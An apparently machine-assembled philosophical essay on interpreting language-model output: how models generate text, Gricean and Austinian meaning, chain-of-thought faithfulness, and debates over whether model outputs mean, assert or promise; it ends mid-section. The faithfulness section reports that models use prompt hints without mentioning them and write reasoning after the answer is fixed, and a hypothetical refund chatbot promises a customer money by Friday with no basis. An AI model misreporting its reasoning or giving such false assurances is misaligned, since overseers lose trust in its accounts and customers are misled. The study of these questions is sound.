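# Interpreting machine-generated text without assuming a speaker's intentions

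## What the question is, and the ideas needed to answer it

Language models often write sentences like "Wait, let me check that again" partway through a problem, before giving an answer. When a person says this, listeners assume that the person doubts a result and is about to go over it. But a language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it is possible that nobody meant anything by the sentence. If so, what function does the sentence serve?

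The question comes up wherever people act on machine-written text. An engineer reading a model's working wants to know whether a check took place. An auditor may have to decide whether a line in a log amounts to a plan, and a court may have to decide whether a false statement misled anyone. People normally settle such questions by asking what the speaker meant. Other methods exist, but they require some knowledge of how machines produce text and a few distinctions from the philosophy of language.

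### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure draws one token, the program adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. For example, if a model produces "Wait, let me check that again", the words before "again" are already part of its input when it computes the probabilities for "again".

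The model's ability to predict comes from pretraining. Developers take an enormous body of mostly human writing (books, websites, academic articles, computer code), have the model predict each next token, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the prediction closer to the token that came next. This gives a model fluency but, as Millière and Buckner point out, no built-in preference for true or useful text. So developers train it further, partly by giving it finished responses to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward may come from a second model that estimates which responses human raters would prefer, or from an automatic test of whether an answer is right.

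Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a convenient example because its developer, DeepSeek, described the training in some detail. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explains that the model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. No part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The model produced sixteen outputs for each question. To calculate each output's "advantage", the training procedure subtracted the group's average reward from the output's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignoring the format reward. Each correct output then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so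 training makes the correct outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

That single number applies to the entire output, so in a correct response, a line that fixed the calculation and a line that contributed nothing receive the same reinforcement.

The company's later model, DeepSeek-R1, had a longer training process. It began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-sounding style. Later stages added more examples, along with rewards for keeping to one language, being helpful, and being harmless.

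### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) gave an influential account of what it is for a speaker to mean something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates it with a driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. She intends you to believe that your own lights are off. She also intends you to recognise this intention, and to believe your lights are off partly because you recognise it. An intention with this structure is a communicative intention.

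The last condition matters in one of Grice's cases, in which Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wants her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt wants her to realise that he wants this. Grice held that Herod still does not *mean* that John is dead, because Salome can see the head, and her reason for believing that John is dead has nothing to do with Herod's intentions.

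Grice also separated what a speaker means from what a sentence means. The sentence "He has not been convicted of a crime yet" means only that he has no conviction so far. Someone who says it will usually also be suggesting that he has done something wrong and that a conviction is coming. The sentence means the same thing whoever uses it, but what a speaker means by it depends on what they intend on that occasion. Philosophers dispute whether a text needs an author's intention to have meaning, and the next section covers their arguments.

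"Wait, let me check that again" fits Grice's original definition slightly awkwardly even when a human says it, because people mutter such things when alone, with no hearer whose beliefs they could be trying to change. Grice revised his definition to cover utterances without an audience. A chain of thought looks more like the muttering than like the headlights, although it differs from both because developers, and sometimes users, read it.

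### What people do in saying something

J. L. Austin, Grice's contemporary at Oxford, studied language as a form of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) illustrates three layers of an utterance with the example of someone at the edge of a frozen pond who tells a friend that the ice is thin. The speaker produces a sentence with a certain content, which Austin called the locutionary act. In saying it she warns her friend, which is the illocutionary act and what most writers now mean by "speech act". Austin called bringing about an effect by saying it the perlocutionary act. The speaker has given a warning whether the friend keeps off the ice or likes a risk and walks onto it.

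Words alone often leave the middle layer open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. When the speaker is human, listeners decide which it is by working out what the speaker is trying to do. A separate section covers the dispute over whether a language model can perform such acts at all, including asserting, promising and lying.

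### Four things "function" can mean

Without a speaker to consult, one can still ask what the function of a text is. The trouble is that the word covers at least four different things:

- conventional function: what people ordinarily use a form of words to do in a language, whoever or whatever produced it this time;
- selected function: the effect for which training reinforced a kind of output, and which therefore explains why the model produces it;
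- causal role: the difference a piece of text makes to what the model goes on to write or do;
- effect on readers: what a text changes in the beliefs or actions of those who read it.

Two of these are related to ideas in J. L. Austin's work. Conventional function is roughly what remains of the illocutionary act when one looks only at the form of words, and effect on readers corresponds to the perlocutionary act but doesn't require a speaker. Selected function comes from thinking about how a mechanism came to be the way it is, and causal role from thinking about how it works.

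Selected function applies to a kind of output across all of training, whereas causal role applies to one occurrence in one text. A smoke alarm's function is to warn of fire, even when burnt toast sets it off. Similarly, training might have reinforced rechecking because it catches errors, even though a particular recheck might catch none.

### The opening sentence under each heading

People conventionally use these words to announce that they are about to verify something. Researchers rely on this convention when they classify the sentences in chains of thought. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a "Verify" stage in its coding scheme, for judging whether a result or method is correct, and lists "Let me check again.." among the indicators. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) annotates sentences in which the model checks something it has already stated, and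 its examples of recomputation include "Wait, let me compute this again carefully." Our sentence would count as verification under both schemes. An annotator could decide this from the wording and the preceding lines, without finding out whether the check affected the answer.

The selected function is much harder to establish. DeepSeek-AI reports that R1-Zero suddenly began using the word "wait" more often during training, and over the whole of training the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training may have reinforced "wait" because going back over a calculation produces more right answers, but these results don't establish that, for two reasons.

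The phrase appeared before any reward was applied. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero's reinforcement learning started, on 500 mathematics questions. The base model already wrote "wait", "Aha" and "verify the problem". Reward may have made such phrases more common, but they must have had an earlier cause. The paper also reports that R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than the base model did, and that this reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. I would not read too much into that last result alone, since hard questions could easily lead to both more rechecking and more mistakes.

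The other difficulty is the shared score described above. If "wait" tends to appear in long, careful, correct responses, training will make it more frequent even where it doesn't help make the response correct.

DeepSeek-R1 adds a further complication because some of its training favored text that readers like. DeepSeek-AI kept a reward for staying in one language, even though it slightly lowered performance in the company's own tests, because people prefer the more readable text. The conversational examples at the start of training may have had a similar influence on phrases like "let me check that again". If so, the words could be there partly because they sound like a person thinking.

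The sentence's causal role has to be examined one occurrence at a time. It may be followed by a real recalculation that corrects a wrong figure, or the model may repeat its steps and reach the same answer. The model's answer may even have been settled well before the sentence appeared. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often go on generating tokens long after their answer is fixed. Such text is usually called "performative" reasoning, a term unrelated to Austin's performative utterances.

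*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the text so far as the state from which the computation continues, and cautions that a passage may function in that computation quite differently from how it reads as a narrative. For instance, "wait" might make a change of method more likely without the model rechecking anything. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models often mark reconsideration with "wait" or "alternatively", which have rather different uses in ordinary English.

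Readers respond to the text they see. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a chain of thought can be persuasive even when it does not reflect how the model reached its decision. DeepSeek-AI's own paper records how its researchers reacted to a passage in which the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and then starts the problem again. They commented, "This is also an aha moment for us".

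All four can differ in a single case. Suppose a model settles on 42 early, writes "Wait, let me check that again", repeats the multiplication and confirms 42. By convention, the sentence introduces a verification. If the model would have answered 42 anyway, the sentence had no causal role in the answer. A reader may well trust the answer more after seeing the sentence. The model may produce such sentences because they led to corrections on other problems during training.

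### Faithfulness

Researchers who study chains of thought more often ask about faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation or chain of thought matches what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* divides faithfulness into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. In other words, a faithful explanation identifies all the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they worked together. A common test is to add a hint to the prompt. According to the survey of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, models frequently use the hint to answer but don't mention it in their chain of thought.

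*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information that decides the answer passes from the prompt into the chain of thought, and from there into the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, there is also a direct path from prompt to answer. This gives two separate tests: whether the chain of thought contains the information needed for the answer (sufficiency), and whether the model uses that information (necessity). A flawless derivation can be sufficient but not necessary if the model took its answer directly from the prompt.

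Faithfulness and causal role are easy to confuse. When someone adds up a column of figures and writes a small 1 above the next column, the 1 affects the total but doesn't describe how the person did the sum. *State over Tokens* argues that reasoning text in general works this way, as a state that holds what the next step needs and that many different computations could have produced. A sentence can therefore affect the answer and still be a useless or misleading account of where the answer came from. A sentence like "Wait, let me check that again" doesn't explain an answer, so its faithfulness depends on whether the model then checks anything.

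### Why intention is set aside, and for how long

Leaving the speaker's intention out of the inquiry is a rule of method, adopted partly because the usual tools of interpretation may not fit machine-generated text. Gvoždiak (2025) argues in *Pragmatics beyond humans* that theories in Grice's tradition rest on assumptions specific to human beings and fit predictive systems poorly. If we begin by asking what the model meant, we accept those assumptions before looking at any evidence. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, similarly leaves open whether models understand, and asks what readers of machine-written scholarship can trace and test in public.

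The rule does not presuppose that models lack intentions. Saying that a language model only predicts tokens does not show that it lacks them. Even a correct description in simpler terms rules out a higher-level capacity only if there is evidence that a system of that sort could not have it. Millière and Buckner call arguing without such evidence the Redescription Fallacy. It is like arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

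Evidence might later support attributing something like an intention to a model. Grice's definition suggests that the model would have to represent a reader, and that this representation would have to shape the text towards changing what the reader believes. For a full communicative intention, the text would also have to be meant to work partly through the reader's recognition of this aim. A rise in the word "wait" during training doesn't show whether a model meets any of these conditions.

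## Arguments about whether text needs an author's intention to have meaning

In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued that the meaning of a text is simply what its author intended. In their best-known example, a walker on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. As she reads it, a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza behind.

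Knapp and Michaels allow the walker only two kinds of explanation. Either an agent such as Wordsworth's ghost or a living sea wrote the lines, which makes them a poem with a meaning, or erosion and other mechanical processes produced marks that only look like words. On this view, a poem cannot exist unless someone meant it.

In a short passage, the essay applies the example to computers. It argues that language without intention is impossible, so "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions". Siraganian quotes this passage with approval in *Against Theory, now with bots!*. She treats the question as empirical and thinks the answer still seems to be no, although she had voice assistants like Siri and Alexa in mind.

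### What literary scholars have made of the wave poem

Some critics hold that words are still words after we learn how they got there. Toril Moi, one of the critics Siraganian answers, points out that the walker recognises a poem at once and would have to deliberately forget what she had read to see mere marks. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover go further, replacing the poem with a peace symbol and arguing that it doesn't matter what made it, because the person who receives a message supplies its meaning.

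Siraganian replies that reading the marks at all means treating them as intended, and that readers can be wrong about this. This will mostly persuade people who already agree with her. A walker could be certain that the sea made the marks and still tell a friend what the first line says, or translate it into French, but she couldn't sensibly ask what the sea meant by it. This is Grice's distinction between what a sentence means and what a speaker means, and Knapp and Michaels deny that the two can be separated.

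The essay found new readers after the release of ChatGPT. Critical Inquiry, which first published it, used it as a starting point for discussing language models in the online forum *Again Theory* (2023). Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, thought this an odd choice because the essay implies little more than that ChatGPT's texts are not really texts and that anyone who finds meaning in them is under a delusion.

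Katz also doubts that we always read human writing to find out what its author intended. He imagines a student who doesn't yet know how academics write and strings together phrases that sound academic. Her teacher learns more from working out how she assembled the essay than from asking what she was trying to say, and the student might not recognise the teacher's account as anything she intended. Bewes, in *What if?*, a reply to Michaels about novels rather than machines, also argues that intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining it. He cites Toni Morrison's *Playing in the Dark*, which finds the history of African Americans in Poe, Cather and Hemingway, regardless of what those writers intended.

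Underwood (2023) offers a more direct challenge in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*. He argues that language models support an idea familiar from Saussure, Barthes and Foucault, that meaning belongs to a language as a collective system more than to the individuals who use it. Developers built models that imitate large bodies of writing instead of individual minds, and the models worked. Underwood contrasts this success with the predictions of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that language needs grounding in what a speaker intends to communicate.

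The success of language models is weaker evidence than Underwood suggests. It shows that the record of how people have used words contains enough information to produce fluent and often correct text. Knapp and Michaels could accept this and reply that a sea that produced good sonnets every morning would still have no intentions. Underwood also notes that models improved when developers trained them to treat a prompt as somebody's instruction, and not just as text to continue. Even a model of collective language seems to benefit from keeping track of who is speaking. Goodlad argues in *Humanities in the Loop* that critics should pay less attention to language as a system and more to how people use it.

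Other scholars discuss meaning without relying on intention. In *Surface Reading LLMs*, Bajohr (2025) thinks critics have concentrated on what lies beneath machine text, such as the data, the companies and the question of machine minds. He asks them to study the text itself, especially its style, because it has "meaning-effects" on readers whether or not a machine is conscious. Bunz (2026), summarising her article *On the Calculation of Meaning*, accepts that machine and human writing can look alike but thinks they relate to the world differently. In her view, a model calculates meaning only from how words are distributed, whereas things in the world help to calibrate the language people use with one another. Bajohr's method suits the study of effects on readers, but when a sentence has two readings, neither approach offers a way to decide which is correct.

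### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach much the same verdict as Knapp and Michaels, but they argue for it step by step:

- An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had intentions of the right kind.
- Language models do not have intentions of that kind.
- Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

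Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that when a chatbot produces the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence has no literal meaning. This is a stronger claim than saying that the chatbot means nothing *by* the sentence, which many people would accept.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguity. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sporting equipment. Suppose Sita sees a sports bat in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and assumes she means that, which would make her right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was still false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though another reading fitted the facts and was the natural one for her listeners.

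Pronouns raise the same problem. Given the sentences "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will assume that Maya was wearing the glasses. But if they know that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, they will probably take "she" to be Sita. "She" and "her" could also refer to different women, one wearing the other's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct, so if a language model produces the sentences, there is no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

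Words like "tall" similarly need a comparison to complete their meaning. Sita babysits Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, and says "Malik is quite tall." This is true if she is comparing him with other boys of his age, whose average height is 102–109 cm (a figure the paper credits to ChatGPT), and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Again, what she had in mind determines whether the sentence is true. When a model produces the sentence, the comparison is left open unless, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow, the output is "piggy-backing" on something in the user's prompt.

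These cases show at most that intentions select a meaning when the words have several possible meanings. To extend the argument to all machine output, Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that every string of letters has several possible meanings, because it could belong to any number of possible languages, and that a speaker's intentions connect it to one set of conventions. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines whether she is speaking Canadian English, in which the sentence is about footwear, or British English, in which it may be about a car. But if she is talking to Canadians in Toronto, she can't mean the car, because she has no reason to think that they would understand her.

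Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions can be implicit, meaning that they are links from her internal representations to her behaviour and require no conscious decision. Sita, for example, has one concept for the animal and another for the sporting equipment. When she says "bat", she intends the animal if the belief that led her to speak contained the animal concept.

Why couldn't a language model have something similar? Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons:

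- Tokenisation splits text according to how often strings of characters occur, and loses information about which pieces carry meaning.
- "Bat" is encoded by the same vector, or list of numbers, in either sense.
- The same architecture can process images or proteins, so nothing in it marks the input as language.
- Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so any implicit intentions it had would be intentions to predict tokens.
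- The program chooses each token partly at random, which means that the same question can receive inconsistent answers.

The point about vectors is only partly right. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems used a single vector for "bank", whether the text was about rivers or money. The transformer, the design behind current language models, starts with a fixed vector for each word but repeatedly recalculates it as a weighted sum of the vectors around it. The vector for "bat" therefore depends on whether the preceding sentence was about caves or cricket, and the difference can affect what the model writes next.

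Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a link between an internal representation and behaviour. Tokenisation can't rule out such a link if the relevant states form later in the computation. This doesn't prove that a model has implicit intentions, and finding out whether it does requires measurements inside the model, which later sections describe.

### Ersatz meaning

If chatbots' outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with a case adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." Someone who finds the trail will read it automatically, in effect pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it, while knowing that none did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that readers supply through such a pretence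 *ersatz* meaning, and think readers do the same with chatbots.

The pretence can be useful. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." You will take "bat" to mean the animal, since that makes the answer relevant and probably true. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, this is the right choice because a reader should pick the interpretation with the greatest expected benefit to her knowledge. Someone who took "bat" to mean the sporting equipment would be choosing badly, but she wouldn't be misunderstanding the output, because on their view it has no meaning.

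Choosing the interpretation most likely to be true works well for the word "bat" because everyone knows which kind can fly. The rule is less helpful to a reader who knows little about the subject, since she can't tell which interpretation that is. It could also lead someone checking a model for errors to excuse mistakes that another reader would act on.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model's outputs assert nothing, readers cannot be learning from them in the way people learn from testimony. They do not explain how readers do learn from these outputs.

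Ersatz meaning is compatible with the idea of conventional function introduced earlier. Even if a chatbot's "Wait, let me check that again" is meaningless, one can still describe what English speakers ordinarily do with those words. The dispute is over whether that description applies to the output itself or only to the pretence that the output has meaning.

### Meaning from the history of a word

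Grindrod offers the fullest reply to the claim that literal meaning requires an intention. He begins with the philosopher Emma Borg's point that intentions may have been necessary to establish a convention without being necessary each time someone follows it. Somebody first used a sign intending it to mean something, other people picked it up, and later users can join the existing practice. This addresses the step from ambiguous sentences to all sentences. Even if marks have no meaning without people who once meant something by them, it doesn't follow that each new use needs its own intention.

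Grindrod develops this with the work of two philosophers. Ruth Millikan explains the meaning of words by their history of reproduction. People keep copying a word or grammatical form partly because of what it does for speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, survive because they give hearers beliefs, and they do so by corresponding to possible states of affairs, which is why they can be true or false. An individual sentence keeps this function even if it fails to perform it. What matters is where it came from, and not what was in the speaker's mind. (This is the history of a form across a whole community, and so differs from the selected function of a model's outputs.)

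This lets Grindrod distinguish a chatbot's text from an ant's trail. The trail looks like a sentence only by coincidence, so the function of the words plays no part in explaining it. A language model has learned from a large record of people using words for particular purposes, and Grindrod argues that it picks up the factors that led them to use each word where they did. Those factors help explain why the model produces the word. He denies that this holds for a program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before. But the difference seems to be one of degree, and he doesn't say how much a system must pick up before its words have meaning.

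The other half of the reply draws on Gareth Evans's account of names, in which a community maintains a body of information about the person or thing that bears a name. "Producers" have direct dealings with the bearer and can add to the information. "Consumers" only draw on it, as everybody alive today does when talking about Aristotle, but they still use the name in the fullest sense. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. Like anyone who talks about Aristotle today, they depend on other people to connect words to things.

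Grindrod has to alter Evans's theory to get this result. Evans thought a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because several practices can share one name. Without that requirement, something else has to settle which practice an output belongs to. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, including the rest of the conversation, can settle it. But he acknowledges that words like "that" remain a problem. The usual alternatives to intention are pointing, tone of voice and what stands out in the surroundings, and a language model has little or no access to these.

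### Can words refer without contact with things?

In 2020, Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning from it. The system has never had contact with bats or briefcases, so it can't intend to refer to them. Philosophers have since named a version of this difficulty the vector grounding problem: a model's vectors may capture how words relate to one another, but nothing seems to connect the vectors to the world.

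Grindrod points out that statistical analysis of text often recovers properties that nobody labelled in the data. In one well-known result, the vector for "king" differed from the vector for "queen" in roughly the same direction as "man" differed from "woman", so the system had picked up something like gender from word patterns. He accepts that this doesn't fully answer the objection, since representing how "queen" relates to "king" is not the same as being able to refer to a queen.

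Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) reply that referring requires less than this. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The claim is false, because Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something false about Peano, because she picked up his name from a community that uses it to refer to him. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, a language model can refer in the same way, since its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

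Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others did. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you aren't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention would be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models couldn't have it. This seems a good answer for ordinary names. But a general intention to use English as others do won't determine whether the "bat" in the window is an animal or a piece of sports equipment, because others use the word for both.

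Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) explain meaning in AI systems without appealing to intentions. They think that theories of meaning have been too centred on human beings, and propose that an AI system can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of the relevant information in its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, then on this view the model refers to the boxer even when it is telling another Muhammad his credit score. Their objection relies partly on the idea that a model has one vector for each name, which, as noted above, doesn't hold throughout a transformer. The example is still a good one, because Cappelen and Dever's principle bases reference on training, and the customer may not have been in the training data.

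Training itself might also connect a model to the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that this could happen when human raters reward a model for saying true things. Grindrod doubts this because he thinks such fine-tuning is too marginal to give a model's text meaning it would otherwise lack. His objection was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero owed most of its success at competition mathematics to reinforcement learning. However, rewarding correct mathematics does not help connect a model to things in the world such as bats.

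### Photocopies and the word "and"

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original does, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) argue that model outputs may have meaning derived in a similar way, because people wrote the training text and meant something by it. On their account, training also makes a model sensitive to whether a string is intelligible, so its outputs preserve intelligibility.

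Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy but deny that the comparison extends to language models. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers had written text with the same statistical patterns as English text, training on it would produce the same model and outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

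This is a fair criticism of what Lederman and Mahowald say about sensitivity, but it doesn't show that outputs lack derived meaning. A photocopier would also treat a page in the imaginary language exactly like a page of English, and the copy would still mean whatever the original meant. The more serious difficulty is that most outputs are new combinations of words rather than copies. Derived meaning fits well when a chatbot prints Wordsworth's stanza because the poem was in its training data, since the wording comes from Wordsworth, which was not true of the marks on the beach. But if a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", there may be no earlier author whose intention could determine which kind of bat it is.

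Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) look for meaning in the relations among words. Their approach, conceptual role semantics, works best for logical words. On this view, a word means "and" if its user is disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately, and to infer either part from "A and B". If a model uses "and" this way, the word means the same as when we use it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND gate has the same structure. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, but the digits could stand for high and low voltage, or for anything else with two states. They argue that the rules give "and" its meaning only if the sentences A and B already express propositions. This reply needs further support, because it assumes that the sentences a model joins with "and" express nothing, which is the point in dispute. Whether or not the reply succeeds, conceptual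 role does little to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word unless a later conclusion in the output fits only one reading.

Una Stojnić's *Context and Coherence* (2021), which Grindrod lists among the works that resist the appeal to intention, argues that linguistic conventions settle what a pronoun refers to, including conventions about how one sentence relates to the next. In the red glasses example, the second sentence might describe what Sita saw, which would make "she" Maya, or it might explain how Sita managed to see so far, which would make "she" Sita. The approach suits machine output because it relies on information in the text. But both relations are possible here, and the reader still needs a way to choose between them.

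### What a reader can rely on when an output is ambiguous

Suppose a lawyer asks a model to summarise a long witness statement, and the summary contains the two sentences about Sita, Maya and the red glasses. The lawyer needs to know who was wearing the glasses.

If Knapp and Michaels or Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the summary doesn't contain an answer. The lawyer may adopt whichever reading seems most useful, but she shouldn't tell anyone that the summary identified Maya. She can still consult the witness's statement, because the witness did mean something by it. On the derived-meaning view, she should also consult the statement, but because the summary is an imperfect copy and the original takes priority wherever the two might differ.

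Grindrod's view gives her somewhat more, since she can rely on the ordinary meanings of "glasses" and "distance", and on the sentences having the form English speakers use to report facts. Deference would let her assume that "red" refers to the colour everyone else calls red. Neither view settles who "she" is. On a theory like Stojnić's, she would look at the surrounding sentences, and if the summary has just mentioned Sita's poor eyesight, that may be enough to identify "she" as Sita.

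The lawyer could also ask the model which woman it meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would count its reply as more meaningless text, which couldn't report an earlier intention because there was none. On Michaelson's proposal, later parts of a conversation can help fix what a word referred to, so the reply might settle which woman the summary refers to. The lawyer would still have to check the statement to find out who was wearing the glasses.

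"Wait, let me check that again" is slightly ambiguous, because "that" could be the last multiplication or the entire solution. A reader usually has no original to consult, and the model can't point to either one. The best evidence is the text that follows. If the model redoes the multiplication, a reader can reasonably take "that" as the multiplication. If it writes "42" and stops, a reader can't tell from the text what "that" refers to.

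## Arguments about whether a language model can assert, promise or lie

Suppose a customer returns a kettle to an online shop and asks the shop's chatbot, which runs on a language model, when she will get her refund. The bot writes, "I promise your refund will arrive by Friday." Nobody has issued the refund yet, the shop's policy allows ten working days, and the bot has no access to the payment system. The customer believes the sentence and plans to pay a bill with the money.

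The bot's sentence means what it ordinarily means in English, unless Knapp and Michaels or Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right. But a sentence can have a meaning without anyone promising or asserting anything. *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel 2022) mentions a sleeper who says "I promise to visit you" and an actor who says on stage that he knew Yorick. The sleeper has made no promise, and the actor has not claimed to have known anyone. The question is whether the bot is like them, or whether it has promised or asserted something, as a clerk would have with the same sentence.

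### What asserting and promising require

Most of the debate is about assertion, or stating something as true. Schlangen (2025) recommends starting there, because "understanding" is too unclear a notion to test directly, whereas one can ask how human assertion works and whether machine assertion works the same way. Philosophers explain human assertion in several ways, and each sets a different test for a machine:

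- expressing a belief: people can assert things they don't believe, so the speaker needn't believe the sentence, but must be the kind of thing that can believe or disbelieve it;
- acting on a communicative intention, as Grice defined it: the speaker must be able to have intentions about a hearer's mind;
- undertaking a commitment: the speaker becomes answerable for the truth of the statement, and so must be something that can owe the hearer a reason or a correction;
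- being subject to a norm: a rule such as "assert only what you know" must apply to the speaker, who may have to understand the rule or be open to some penalty for breaking it.

Promises add an obligation to do something. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, emphasises that people owe both true statements and kept promises to someone in particular. If a clerk promises the customer her money by Friday and it doesn't come, the customer, but not a stranger, is entitled to an apology. The clerk has also told the customer that the money will come by Friday, so the sentence is both an assertion and a promise, and the bot's sentence has to be judged as both.

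### Whether a model can have intentions about a reader's mind

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues from the requirement of a communicative intention. He doesn't deny that language models have intentions. He denies that they can have intentions *about mental states*, and his argument runs as follows:

- A system that learns only from statistical data cannot learn what causes what.
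- Theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, is a theory about causes.
- Language models therefore have no theory of mind, and no concept of a belief or an intention.
- To perform a speech act, a speaker must have a communicative intention, and so needs those concepts.
- Language models therefore cannot perform speech acts.

Tiehen takes the opening premise from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think droughts explain this, because long dry spells there tend to lead to prayers and, eventually, rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is greater than P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)), the probability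 of rain if someone makes the church pray, may not be. The correlation is the same whether prayer causes rain or drought causes both, so more data of the same kind can't show which is true. Pearl thinks a learner has to start with some causal assumptions, and that standard deep learning models have none.

If this is right, the refund bot has learned when sentences like "I promise your refund will arrive by Friday" tend to occur, but not that they can lead a customer to believe something. Tiehen imagines a church chatbot that writes "Please God, make it rain" whenever somebody mentions a drought, and calls it a "prayer parrot".

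The premise about learning is doubtful for systems trained on language. Besides correlations, their data includes reports of experiments, instructions for repairing boilers, and explanations of why some correlations are misleading. A person can learn from a book that smoking causes cancer without running a trial, although Tiehen could reply that the reader already has the concept of a cause. Reinforcement learning raises a further problem for him, because the model's output affects the reward, which is closer to intervening than to observing. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial and mainly aims to show what follows from it.

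Models also do well on tests of theory of mind. In one test, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the original folder. Tiehen suggests that a model could do this by learning how words like "belief" and "look for" go together, without representing any mental states. That is possible, but we can't tell from a correct answer whether it is true. Tiehen prefers this explanation partly because he holds that models cannot learn causes, and that premise is doubtful. He also argues that language models lack a kind of behaviour that a system with a theory of mind would show.

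The requirement of a communicative intention may also be too strict for people. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) cites evidence that adults often converse without reasoning about each other's minds in this way. Tiehen accepts that his argument might fail if asserting is only expressing a belief, since a speaker might be able to express a belief without having the concept of one.

### Whether a speaker needs goals of its own

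A different argument against machine speech acts is that speaking is a kind of acting, acting requires pursuing a goal of one's own, and a language model has only the goals its makers gave it. This version of the argument goes back to Kant's distinction between a watch, whose maker determines everything it does, and an organism, which keeps itself alive without instructions from outside.

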